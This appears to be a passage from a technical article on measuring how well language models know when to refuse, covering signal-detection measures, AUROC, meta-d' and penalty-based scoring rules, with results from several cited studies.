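The estimate is also based on a fixed cut-off for refusals, but a model may refuse a question on one run and answer it on the next. Suppose that in one half of a test, a model has a 30% chance of refusing each question and a 30% chance of getting it wrong, and that both chances are 70% in the other half. The questions it is more likely to refuse are then exactly those it is more likely to get wrong, so the index should be 1 by definition. But if refusals and errors are otherwise independent, an average of 290 of 1,000 questions would be refused in one pass and wrong in the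 other, and the estimate would be only about 0.24.

This could help explain an odd result for Qwen3-32B. On a mixed set of factual questions, the model's refusal rate over repeated samples separated right from wrong answers very well, scoring above 0.91 on a scale where chance is 0.5. Pan and colleagues say this measure's pattern of overconfidence matches the model's index of 0.34 on SimpleQA. The two figures come from different questions, but 0.91 indicates far better discrimination than 0.34.

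The index also required about 25% more questions than the F-score or accuracy on answered questions to reach the same stability. It can take extreme values when a model refuses few questions. For example, a model that refuses five questions and gets all five wrong when forced to answer has an index of 1, even if it answers hundreds of other questions wrongly.

Lucky guesses lower the index in multiple-choice tests. Suppose Model B's 400 wrong answers were blind guesses and the same questions had four options. A quarter of those answers would become right, 40 among the answered questions and 60 among the refused ones. The index would fall from 0.75 to about 0.62, although the model knows the same facts and refuses the same questions. Correcting both rows of the table for guessing before the fit would restore the original value, but only if the guesses were blind. A model that answered only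 what it knew would keep an index of 1 despite lucky guesses on the questions it refused, because none of its answers would be wrong.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory deals with a more general form of the same problem. In a classic experiment, a person says whether a faint signal is present. The evidence varies from trial to trial but is stronger on average when there is a signal. The person says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion.

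Two rates describe the results. The hit rate $H$ is the share of trials with a signal on which the person says "yes", and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of trials without one on which they say "yes". If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, the distance between their centers is the sensitivity, $d'$ (pronounced "d prime"). The criterion is $c$:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right].$$

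A person who wants to avoid false alarms can raise the criterion, which lowers both rates but leaves $d'$ unchanged.

For refusals, the "signal" is that the model would be right if forced to answer, and answering counts as saying "yes". The three invented models then have these results.

| | Model A | Model B | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate: answers when it would be right | 70% | 90% | 40% |
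| False-alarm rate: answers when it would be wrong | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 0 | 1.53 | 0 |
| Criterion, $c$ | −0.52 | −0.51 | 0.25 |

Models A and B have almost the same criterion but differ in sensitivity. Model D is as sensitive as A but has a higher criterion, meaning it is more cautious.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used this $d'$ to compare what models claim to know with what they get right. They asked each model trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. Their "raw alignment" is the share of questions on which the model's yes or no matched whether it answered correctly.

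| | Accuracy | Said yes | Raw alignment | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 92.6% | 84.7% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 96.3% | 90.7% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 82.2% | 81.9% | 0.95 |

Gemini had the highest alignment and the lowest $d'$. Based on the published shares, it said yes to about 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong. For Claude, these figures were about 84% and 52%, a larger difference. A "no" was still weak evidence of an error, because Claude was right on 82% of the questions it claimed not to know, and Gemini on 77%. Alignment favors saying yes when a model is usually right, and all three models would have scored higher on it by saying yes every time.

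Park and colleagues also trained small models to improve on this measure. They made many slightly altered copies of a model and moved the original towards those that answered correctly and judged their own knowledge correctly. This raised the $d'$ of Qwen2.5 3B from 0.29 to 1.02.

### Confidence ratings and AUROC

A refusal shows only which side of the confidence cut-off a question falls on. If a model instead rates its confidence in each answer, a tester can try every cut-off on the same answers.

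For each cut-off, the tester calculates the share of right answers above it and the share of wrong answers above it, then plots one against the other to draw the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. Kumaran and colleagues used the same measure to judge stated confidence.

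Recording only whether Model B answered or refused each question gives one point on such a curve, where 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones are above the cut-off. The rest of the curve has to be inferred from an assumption, such as the two bell curves. Ratings supply more points, so a tester can check the assumption and see how many right answers would be lost with a stricter cut-off. They can also show doubt about questions the model went on to answer.

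### Correcting for how well the model does the task

Servajean and Servajean use two-choice tasks to demonstrate a weakness of AUROC, which is that it depends partly on how strong the model's evidence is. A model that is good at a task usually has strong evidence when it is right and makes most of its errors when the evidence is weak, so its confidence can easily separate right from wrong answers. On a task where the evidence is always weak, the same model would have a lower AUROC even if it used all the evidence it had.

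The measure meta-$d'$ addresses this. In a two-choice task, $d'$ describes how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of item, such as positive and negative sentences. An ideal observer with that $d'$ would base its confidence on all the evidence behind its choice. Meta-$d'$ is the $d'$ that such an observer would need in order to produce the ratings that the model actually gave. The ratio

$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

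is 1 if the model's ratings are as informative as its choices allow, and lower if some of the information is lost.

Servajean and Servajean had three models rate their confidence from 1 to 5 in three tasks, with 20,000 trials per model in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others. The tasks were to decide whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it.

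| | $d'$ | $M$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, sentiment | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5, speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5, missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, sentiment | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, speech or writing | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508, sentiment | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
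| Mistral-Medium-2508, speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508, missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

DeepSeek's confidence was quite informative on the sentiment task and nearly useless on the missing "the" task, as measured by AUROC. The ratio was almost the same on both, so the difference in AUROC comes from the model being worse at the second task. The two measures can also rank results in opposite orders. For example, DeepSeek on sentiment had a higher AUROC but a lower ratio than Mistral on speech and writing.

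None of the nine ratios reached 1, so every model lost some of the information behind its choices. Servajean and Servajean acknowledge that recent work in psychology has challenged the claim that the ratio is completely independent of $d'$ and of general overconfidence.

AUROC may be more useful, though, for someone deciding which answers to trust, because they need to know how well the ratings separate right from wrong answers, regardless of what limits that separation. The ratio is better for comparing self-knowledge between models of different ability.

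### Changing caution without changing sensitivity

The same two-choice tasks test whether a prompt can change a model's criterion alone, as the Refusal Index assumes. Servajean and Servajean warned the models that one of the two answers was high-risk, then switched the warning to the other answer. In the sentiment task, the switch moved GPT-5's criterion from −0.63 to 0.93, which means the model became less likely to give whichever answer was labelled high-risk. DeepSeek's criterion moved only from 0.14 to 0.31.

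In most comparisons, the warnings had no clear effect on sensitivity ($d'$). But GPT-5's $d'$ differed by 41% between two prompts in the missing-"the" task, and by 18% between two in the speech task. The models couldn't refuse in this experiment, so it doesn't test the Refusal Index directly, but it shows that wording meant to change a model's caution can also change how well it performs.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, asked the same question about temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the criterion as expected, but also raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.15. A higher temperature changes the answer that the model is supposed to be confident about, whereas paying people more for hits changes how willing they are to say "yes" but not the signal in front of them.

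The size of this effect is uncertain because the study used an automatic scoring method that later turned out to be unreliable. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, also by Cacioli, used corrected scores and found that varying the temperature between 0.3 and 1.0 barely changed how informative confidence was for three of four models, although their accuracy fell.

### More than two options

Meta-$d'$ was designed for tasks with two possible answers, and most tests of knowledge have four options or none. Relabeling every answer as right or wrong creates the two kinds of item that the measure needs, but Cacioli argues that this makes the ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$ meaningless. In a two-choice task, $d'$ comes from the choices and meta-$d'$ from the ratings. After the relabeling, both come from the same table of ratings for right and wrong answers, so the ratio stays near 1 whatever the model knows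 about itself. The remaining variation reflects the widths of the two bell curves. In Cacioli's data, the ratios had a rank correlation of 0.95 with a measure of those widths.

An earlier version of the paper had used the ratio in this way. The version of July 2026 replaces it with the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the model's confidence removes:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}.$$

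Here $H$ is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing the confidence, and $I$ is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. The measure works with any number of options, and also for refusals. Model B's refusals would remove about 22% of the uncertainty about whether its forced answers are right, and those of Models A and D would remove none.

Cacioli applied it to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which answered 8,000 trivia and search questions at seven temperatures. Confidence in each answer was the average log-probability the model assigned to the answer's words. On the trivia questions, confidence removed 30% of the uncertainty for the base version of Llama 3 8B, 26% for the instruction-tuned version, 21% for Mistral 7B and 15% for Gemma 2 9B.

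These differences affect how much a model gains by refusing. Gemma was the most accurate of the four, with 62.7% right. Keeping only the more confident half of its answers raised this to 80.1%. The same step raised the instruction-tuned Llama from 58.4% to 82.8%, putting it ahead of Gemma. Ranking the four models by the new measure gave the same order as ranking them by gain in accuracy. With only four models, this would happen by chance one time in 24. AUROC also gave the same order, so the new measure added no information about this ranking.

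The paper's corrections show how much such results depend on marking answers correctly. Earlier versions reported that the least accurate models had the most informative confidence, but the automatic scorer often missed a right answer inside a longer sentence. It rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After the correction, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13.3 points, and it fell from first to third in how informative its confidence was. The link between lower accuracy and more informative confidence weakened on one dataset and disappeared on the other. People judged 18.4% of the answers that the corrected scorer still rejected to be right.

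Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because a script can check the chosen letter against the answer key. But they make lucky guesses more likely. These guesses count as correct answers given with low confidence, which makes a model's confidence look less informative.

### Stated confidence and the decision to refuse

A model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on three sets of questions. The three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of each model's ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those, barely above its overall accuracy of 78%. If it refused whenever its stated confidence fell below 90, it would still answer at least two thirds of the questions, including many it got wrong.

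Dai and Wang report that a scale from 0 to 20 works better, raising the ratio $M$ from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick and from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2. But they calculate both parts of the ratio from right and wrong answers and their ratings, the method Cacioli rejects. Their AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini is also hard to reconcile with its ratings. So many of those ratings are tied at 100, for answers with nearly average accuracy, that AUROC could reach only about 0.57 if the three datasets were alike. The finding that ratings cluster on a few numbers doesn't depend on either statistic.

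A model's rating can be informative without determining whether the model refuses. Park and colleagues compared the two by adding an instruction to their trivia questions to return "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5 7B's separate yes-or-no report of whether it knew the answer matched the correctness of its answer on 61.65% of the questions. The report, the decision to refuse and the correctness of the answer all agreed on only 34.93%. On at least 26.7% of the questions, therefore, the model claimed to know the answer but refused, or claimed not to know it but answered.

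Some of this may be due to the wording, because asking a model whether it knows the answer is different from telling it that it may refuse. A model might also report doubt accurately but have learned to answer anyway. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o's stated confidence only partly explains when it refuses. A tester who wants to know which questions a model will refuse therefore has to give it the chance to do so.

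## Scoring rules that penalise wrong answers

Whether a model should refuse a question depends on what a wrong answer costs. Some tests set this cost explicitly. A right answer earns one mark, a wrong answer loses $w$ marks, and a refusal earns nothing. If the model's answer has a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - w(1 - p).$$

This is more than a refusal earns when

$$p > \frac{w}{1 + w}.$$

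The next table shows this threshold for five penalties, and what a guess earns on average in a test with four options.

| Penalty $w$ | Answer if the chance of being right is above | Blind guess | Guess with two options ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.00 | −1.00 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.50 | −4.00 |

With no penalty, refusing never scores more than answering. A penalty of 1/3 gives a blind guess an average score of zero, but a model that can rule out even one option still gains on average by guessing. With a penalty of 1, a model gains on average by answering only if its chance of being correct is above one half, which is also the threshold under the self-awareness score.

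A penalty can change which model ranks first even if no model changes its behavior. The table below applies the five penalties to the invented test of 1,000 questions. On this test, Models A and D refuse at random, while Model B mostly refuses questions it would get wrong.

| | $w = 0$ | $w = 1/3$ | $w = 1$ | $w = 3$ | $w = 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 600 | 467 | 200 | −600 | −3,000 |
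| Model A | 420 | 327 | 140 | −420 | −2,100 |
| Model B | 540 | 487 | 380 | 60 | −900 |
| Model D | 240 | 187 | 80 | −240 | −1,200 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model B scores highest at the three middle penalties. At a penalty of 9, refusing every question scores highest, because only 77% of Model B's answers are right, which is below the 90% threshold. Model A scores higher than Model D at low penalties and lower at high ones, although neither can distinguish the questions it would get wrong from those it would get right. If the tester applies a penalty without telling the models, the score partly measures how well each model's usual tendency to refuse suits that penalty.

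### The reject option

A pattern recognition program assigns each input to a class, such as the letter an image shows, and may have a reject option that lets it leave an input unclassified. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow with the optimal rule for using this option, which is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds a threshold set by the penalties for wrong answers and for rejections.

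The threshold formula is the same rule written in marks. Compared with a right answer, a refusal costs 1 mark and a wrong answer costs $1 + w$. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

$$(1 - p)(1 + w) > 1,$$

which rearranges to $p < w/(1 + w)$.

The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are accurate. It implies that raising the penalty can turn answers into refusals, but not the reverse, as long as the model's confidence in each answer stays the same. A tester can check this without knowing the confidence levels.

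### Penalties in exams

In exams, the correction for guessing sets the penalty at one divided by the number of wrong options. With $C$ options, $w = 1/(C - 1)$, and the threshold becomes $1/C$, which is the guessing floor. The Dutch progress test, which roughly 10,000 medical students take four times a year, uses this penalty. According to *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* (2017), its 200 questions have two to five options, so the penalty ranges from 1 mark to a quarter of a mark. A student should answer a two-option question only if more than 50% sure, and a five-option question only if more than 20% sure.

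Penalising wrong answers is meant to remove the marks that students gain by luck. *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades* gives a second purpose, to encourage medical students to recognize what they don't know, a habit they will need with patients. When wrong answers carry no penalty, students answer nearly every question.

The drawback of penalising wrong answers is that scores also reflect how willing students are to take risks. Suppose two students each know 120 of 200 four-option answers and can narrow each of the other 80 down to two options. One answers all 80, gets about 40 right and 40 wrong, and gains about 27 marks after the penalty, for a total of about 147. The other knows just as much but skips those 80 questions and scores 120.

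Exam researchers call this construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores caused by something other than what the test is meant to measure. Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015), in *The don't know option in progress testing*, studied the option with this problem and students' risk-taking in mind. According to *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, risk-averse students tend to choose the question mark, while those readier to take risks attempt more answers. The concern also applies outside medicine and without a penalty. *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the "Don't Know" Response Option* (2024), on tests of autism knowledge, lists the masking of partial knowledge among the main objections to offering "don't know".

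A larger penalty would have removed the difference between the two students' expected scores. Right-minus-wrong scoring, which *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* lists as another common method, deducts a full mark for every wrong answer. Guessing between two options would gain nothing on average, so both students would have an expected score of 120. But students who could only narrow the questions down to three options would lose marks on average by guessing. No single penalty stops willingness to guess from affecting the expected score for every degree of partial knowledge.

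### Right-or-wrong grading

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary grading teaches models to guess, because most tests reward only right answers. Developers use test scores to choose their data, training methods and models. A separate test for invented answers does little to offset this if most other tests reward guessing. The researchers examined ten widely used benchmarks, nine of which grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, may rate "I don't know" lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

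A revised version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, told always to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
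| GPT-5-mini, told always to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

Without a stated scoring rule, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. A penalty of more than about 0.08 marks per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

The last row also works as a rough second pass. When GPT-5-mini was told to guess, the share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had refused, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. It had therefore mostly refused questions it couldn't answer, and it got no credit for those refusals under ordinary accuracy.

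### Stating the threshold in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. The 2025 version tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, because a wrong answer loses $t/(1 - t)$ marks. This expression is the threshold formula solved for the penalty. The paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.

The idea comes partly from exams such as the older US SAT and several Indian entrance exams, which penalized wrong answers and stated the penalty in their instructions. For models, the researchers argue that announcing the threshold makes comparisons fair. A single model that is told the threshold can in principle do best at every threshold by adjusting when it refuses. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model will do better under some penalties and a bold one under others.

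The 2026 version calls such questions "open rubric" and usually states a reward for refusing instead of a penalty for errors. A right answer earns 1, a refusal earns $t$ and a wrong answer earns 0. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1 - t$ gives back 1, 0 and $-w$, so the best decisions are the same under both scoring rules.

These are the average scores per question for four leading models of the time on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

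| | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models scored higher when the prompt stated the scoring rule. They also refused more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to refuse every question.

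The experiment mainly tested which scoring rule would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces errors. In this method, a model answers twice and refuses if the two answers disagree. This lowered ordinary accuracy for every model (Grok 4's fell from 0.49 to 0.36) but raised every score under a stated penalty of 1. The paper reports that the method also helps under a stated penalty of zero, but there the model picked the better of its two answers instead of refusing, so that gain comes from a different method.

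Penalties are already in use, mostly with $w = 1$. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The AA-Omniscience index does the same, although its prompt doesn't give the size of the penalty. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) scores a reasoning method under penalties from 0 to 1. For one DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, the method lowered the total from 14.31 to 13.98 marks without a penalty and raised it from −1.38 to −0.78 with a penalty of 1. These totals imply that the method led to about 0.9 fewer wrong answers and 0.3 fewer right ones, so it raises the total when the penalty exceeds about 0.36.

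### RiskEval

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse more often as the stated penalty rises. Its framework, RiskEval, gives a model the scoring rule, asks for its best answer and its confidence, and lets it reply "ABSTAIN" instead. The penalty ranges from 0.1 to 100, so the confidence threshold for answering ranges from 9% to 99%. The threshold is not in the prompt, so the model has to work it out.

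The researchers ran ten models on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), school mathematics (GSM8K) and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. For the last two, they used 128 questions at each penalty. Refusal rates and stated confidence barely changed with the penalty. Also telling the models to use this confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

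The next table shows the average scores of five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more. The scores are divided by $1 + w$ so that different penalties can be compared, and a model that refused every question would score 0. The last column shows what each model would have scored if the researchers had applied the threshold formula to its stated confidence.

| | Stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Actual score | Score with the formula |
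|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

GPT-5-nano most clearly failed to act on its stated doubt. With a penalty of 10, it should have answered only when its confidence was above 91%, but its average confidence was 51% and it kept answering. Qwen3-Next lost marks mainly because its confidence was far too high. A model with 94% confidence should answer when the penalty is 10, and where Qwen3-Next's decisions didn't fit its confidence, the confidence was usually close to the threshold. A flat refusal rate therefore doesn't show by itself that a model fails to act on its confidence.

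Wang, Zhou and colleagues take the improvement in the last column as a sign that the models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't use it. The evidence for this is weak on these questions, because none of the ten models reached a score of zero even with the formula. Most of the improvement could come from refusing more often, regardless of which questions the formula selected. On GPQA Diamond, averaged over all penalties, all ten models did better with the formula, and nine of them scored above zero.

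The prompt may also have discouraged refusals. It told the models to provide their best answer, even in the version that also told them to refuse when they weren't confident enough.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also describes leading models as "effectively penalty-blind" when the prompt states the penalty. Kim and Jung's penalties barely affected how often models picked an option when the correct one had been removed. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested may have responded differently because of the wording of the prompts, which stated the threshold as well as the marks. The studies also used different models and questions, so their results can't show whether the wording caused the difference.

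### When the prompt names the threshold

Moon used Kalai and colleagues' wording to test their proposal on small open models. The main experiment covers four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saved at different stages of training to give 12 versions in total. Some prompts also limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table shows refusal rates on 500 factual questions, in percent.

| | Threshold 50% | Threshold 90% | Threshold 50%, with the line | Threshold 90%, with the line |
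|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24 | 19 | 93 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 80 | 68 | 97 | 98 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 19 | 63 | 66 |
| Phi-4 | 17 | 14 | 38 | 41 |

The added line had a far larger effect than the threshold. Without the line, the 12 versions on average refused slightly less at the stricter threshold, the opposite of what the rule requires. With the line, they refused so often that their average rate had little room to rise at the stricter threshold. But Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 had plenty of room, and their rates rose by only about 3 points.

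Individual questions show the same failure. On between 1.4% and 40.1% of the questions, depending on the version, the model refused at one threshold but answered at a stricter one. No fixed level of confidence can explain this, although stating a threshold might change the model's confidence.

To take self-knowledge out of the task, Moon showed the models one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was right and asked whether to give it. They only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the 12 versions averaged 0.037. The average rose to 0.182 when Moon posed the same choice without a question or answer. So these models applied the rule poorly even when they didn't have to judge their own knowledge. Qwen3-14B did better, with 0.46, but hardly changed its refusals when it had to judge its own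 answers.

Moon also applied the threshold outside the model. The model first answered every question, then judged in a new conversation whether its answer was right. Moon converted these judgments into probabilities using questions with known answers, and kept only the answers whose probability was above the threshold. This left 46% of the answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50%, the method clearly beat the prompt with the added line, but at 75% the difference was too small to be sure of. When Moon set up the conversion on one set of questions and used it on another, the result at 75% could be worse than refusing every question.

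These results may not hold for stronger models. On a set of SimpleQA questions, none of the four released models in Moon's main experiment clearly refused more at a 90% threshold than at 75%, whereas leading models did. But a model that refuses more as the threshold rises may still not follow the rule closely. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o refused 47% of questions even when the stated threshold was only 10%.

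### Training with a penalty

A penalty can affect refusals more when it is part of training. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, a model in training receives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Changing $\lambda$ produced models with different levels of caution on logic puzzles, mathematics and medical questions. Models trained for one penalty did better than a single model trained to adapt to a stated penalty, so a single model that is best at every threshold is still mostly a theoretical possibility.

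Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 30%, which it hadn't seen in training, it answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter threshold of 50%. At 75%, it answered only 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 93%. The same training with four thresholds made the model answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the added sentence still made it answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

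### What a stated penalty measures

A stated penalty specifies how cautious the tester wants a model to be. Without one, nobody can say whether a model that refuses 60% of the questions is too cautious. With a penalty of 3, it is too cautious if it refuses questions it would answer correctly more than 75% of the time.

The cost is that the score combines several abilities. Suppose the penalty is 3 and a model answers a group of questions on which it is right 60% of the time. It loses 0.6 marks per question on average, and there are at least three possible reasons:

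- It is 60% sure, but wrongly works out the threshold as 50%. This is an error in arithmetic.
- It is 60% sure and knows that the threshold is 75%, but answers anyway. This is a failure to follow the rule.
- It is 90% sure. This is a failure of self-knowledge.

The tester can spare the model the arithmetic by stating the threshold along with the penalty. To separate the other two, the tester can collect a forced answer and a confidence for every question, apply the threshold to each confidence, and compare the resulting decisions with the model's own. Splitting up the task may also help the model. According to Moon, a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues found that leading models chose better when the researchers separated answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

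High penalties make a score sensitive to grading errors. If 10% of the answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 0.9 − 9 × 0.1 = 0 with a penalty of 9, the same as a model that refuses everything. At a threshold of 90% in Moon's experiment, regrading about three replies per model version would have erased the difference between the outside threshold and the prompt with the added line. A few moderate penalties, with the counts of right answers, wrong answers and refusals published for each, are easier to interpret than one severe penalty.

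As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. A model could follow every stated rule in a test and still guess freely in ordinary use, so a tester also needs results from prompts that don't mention scoring.
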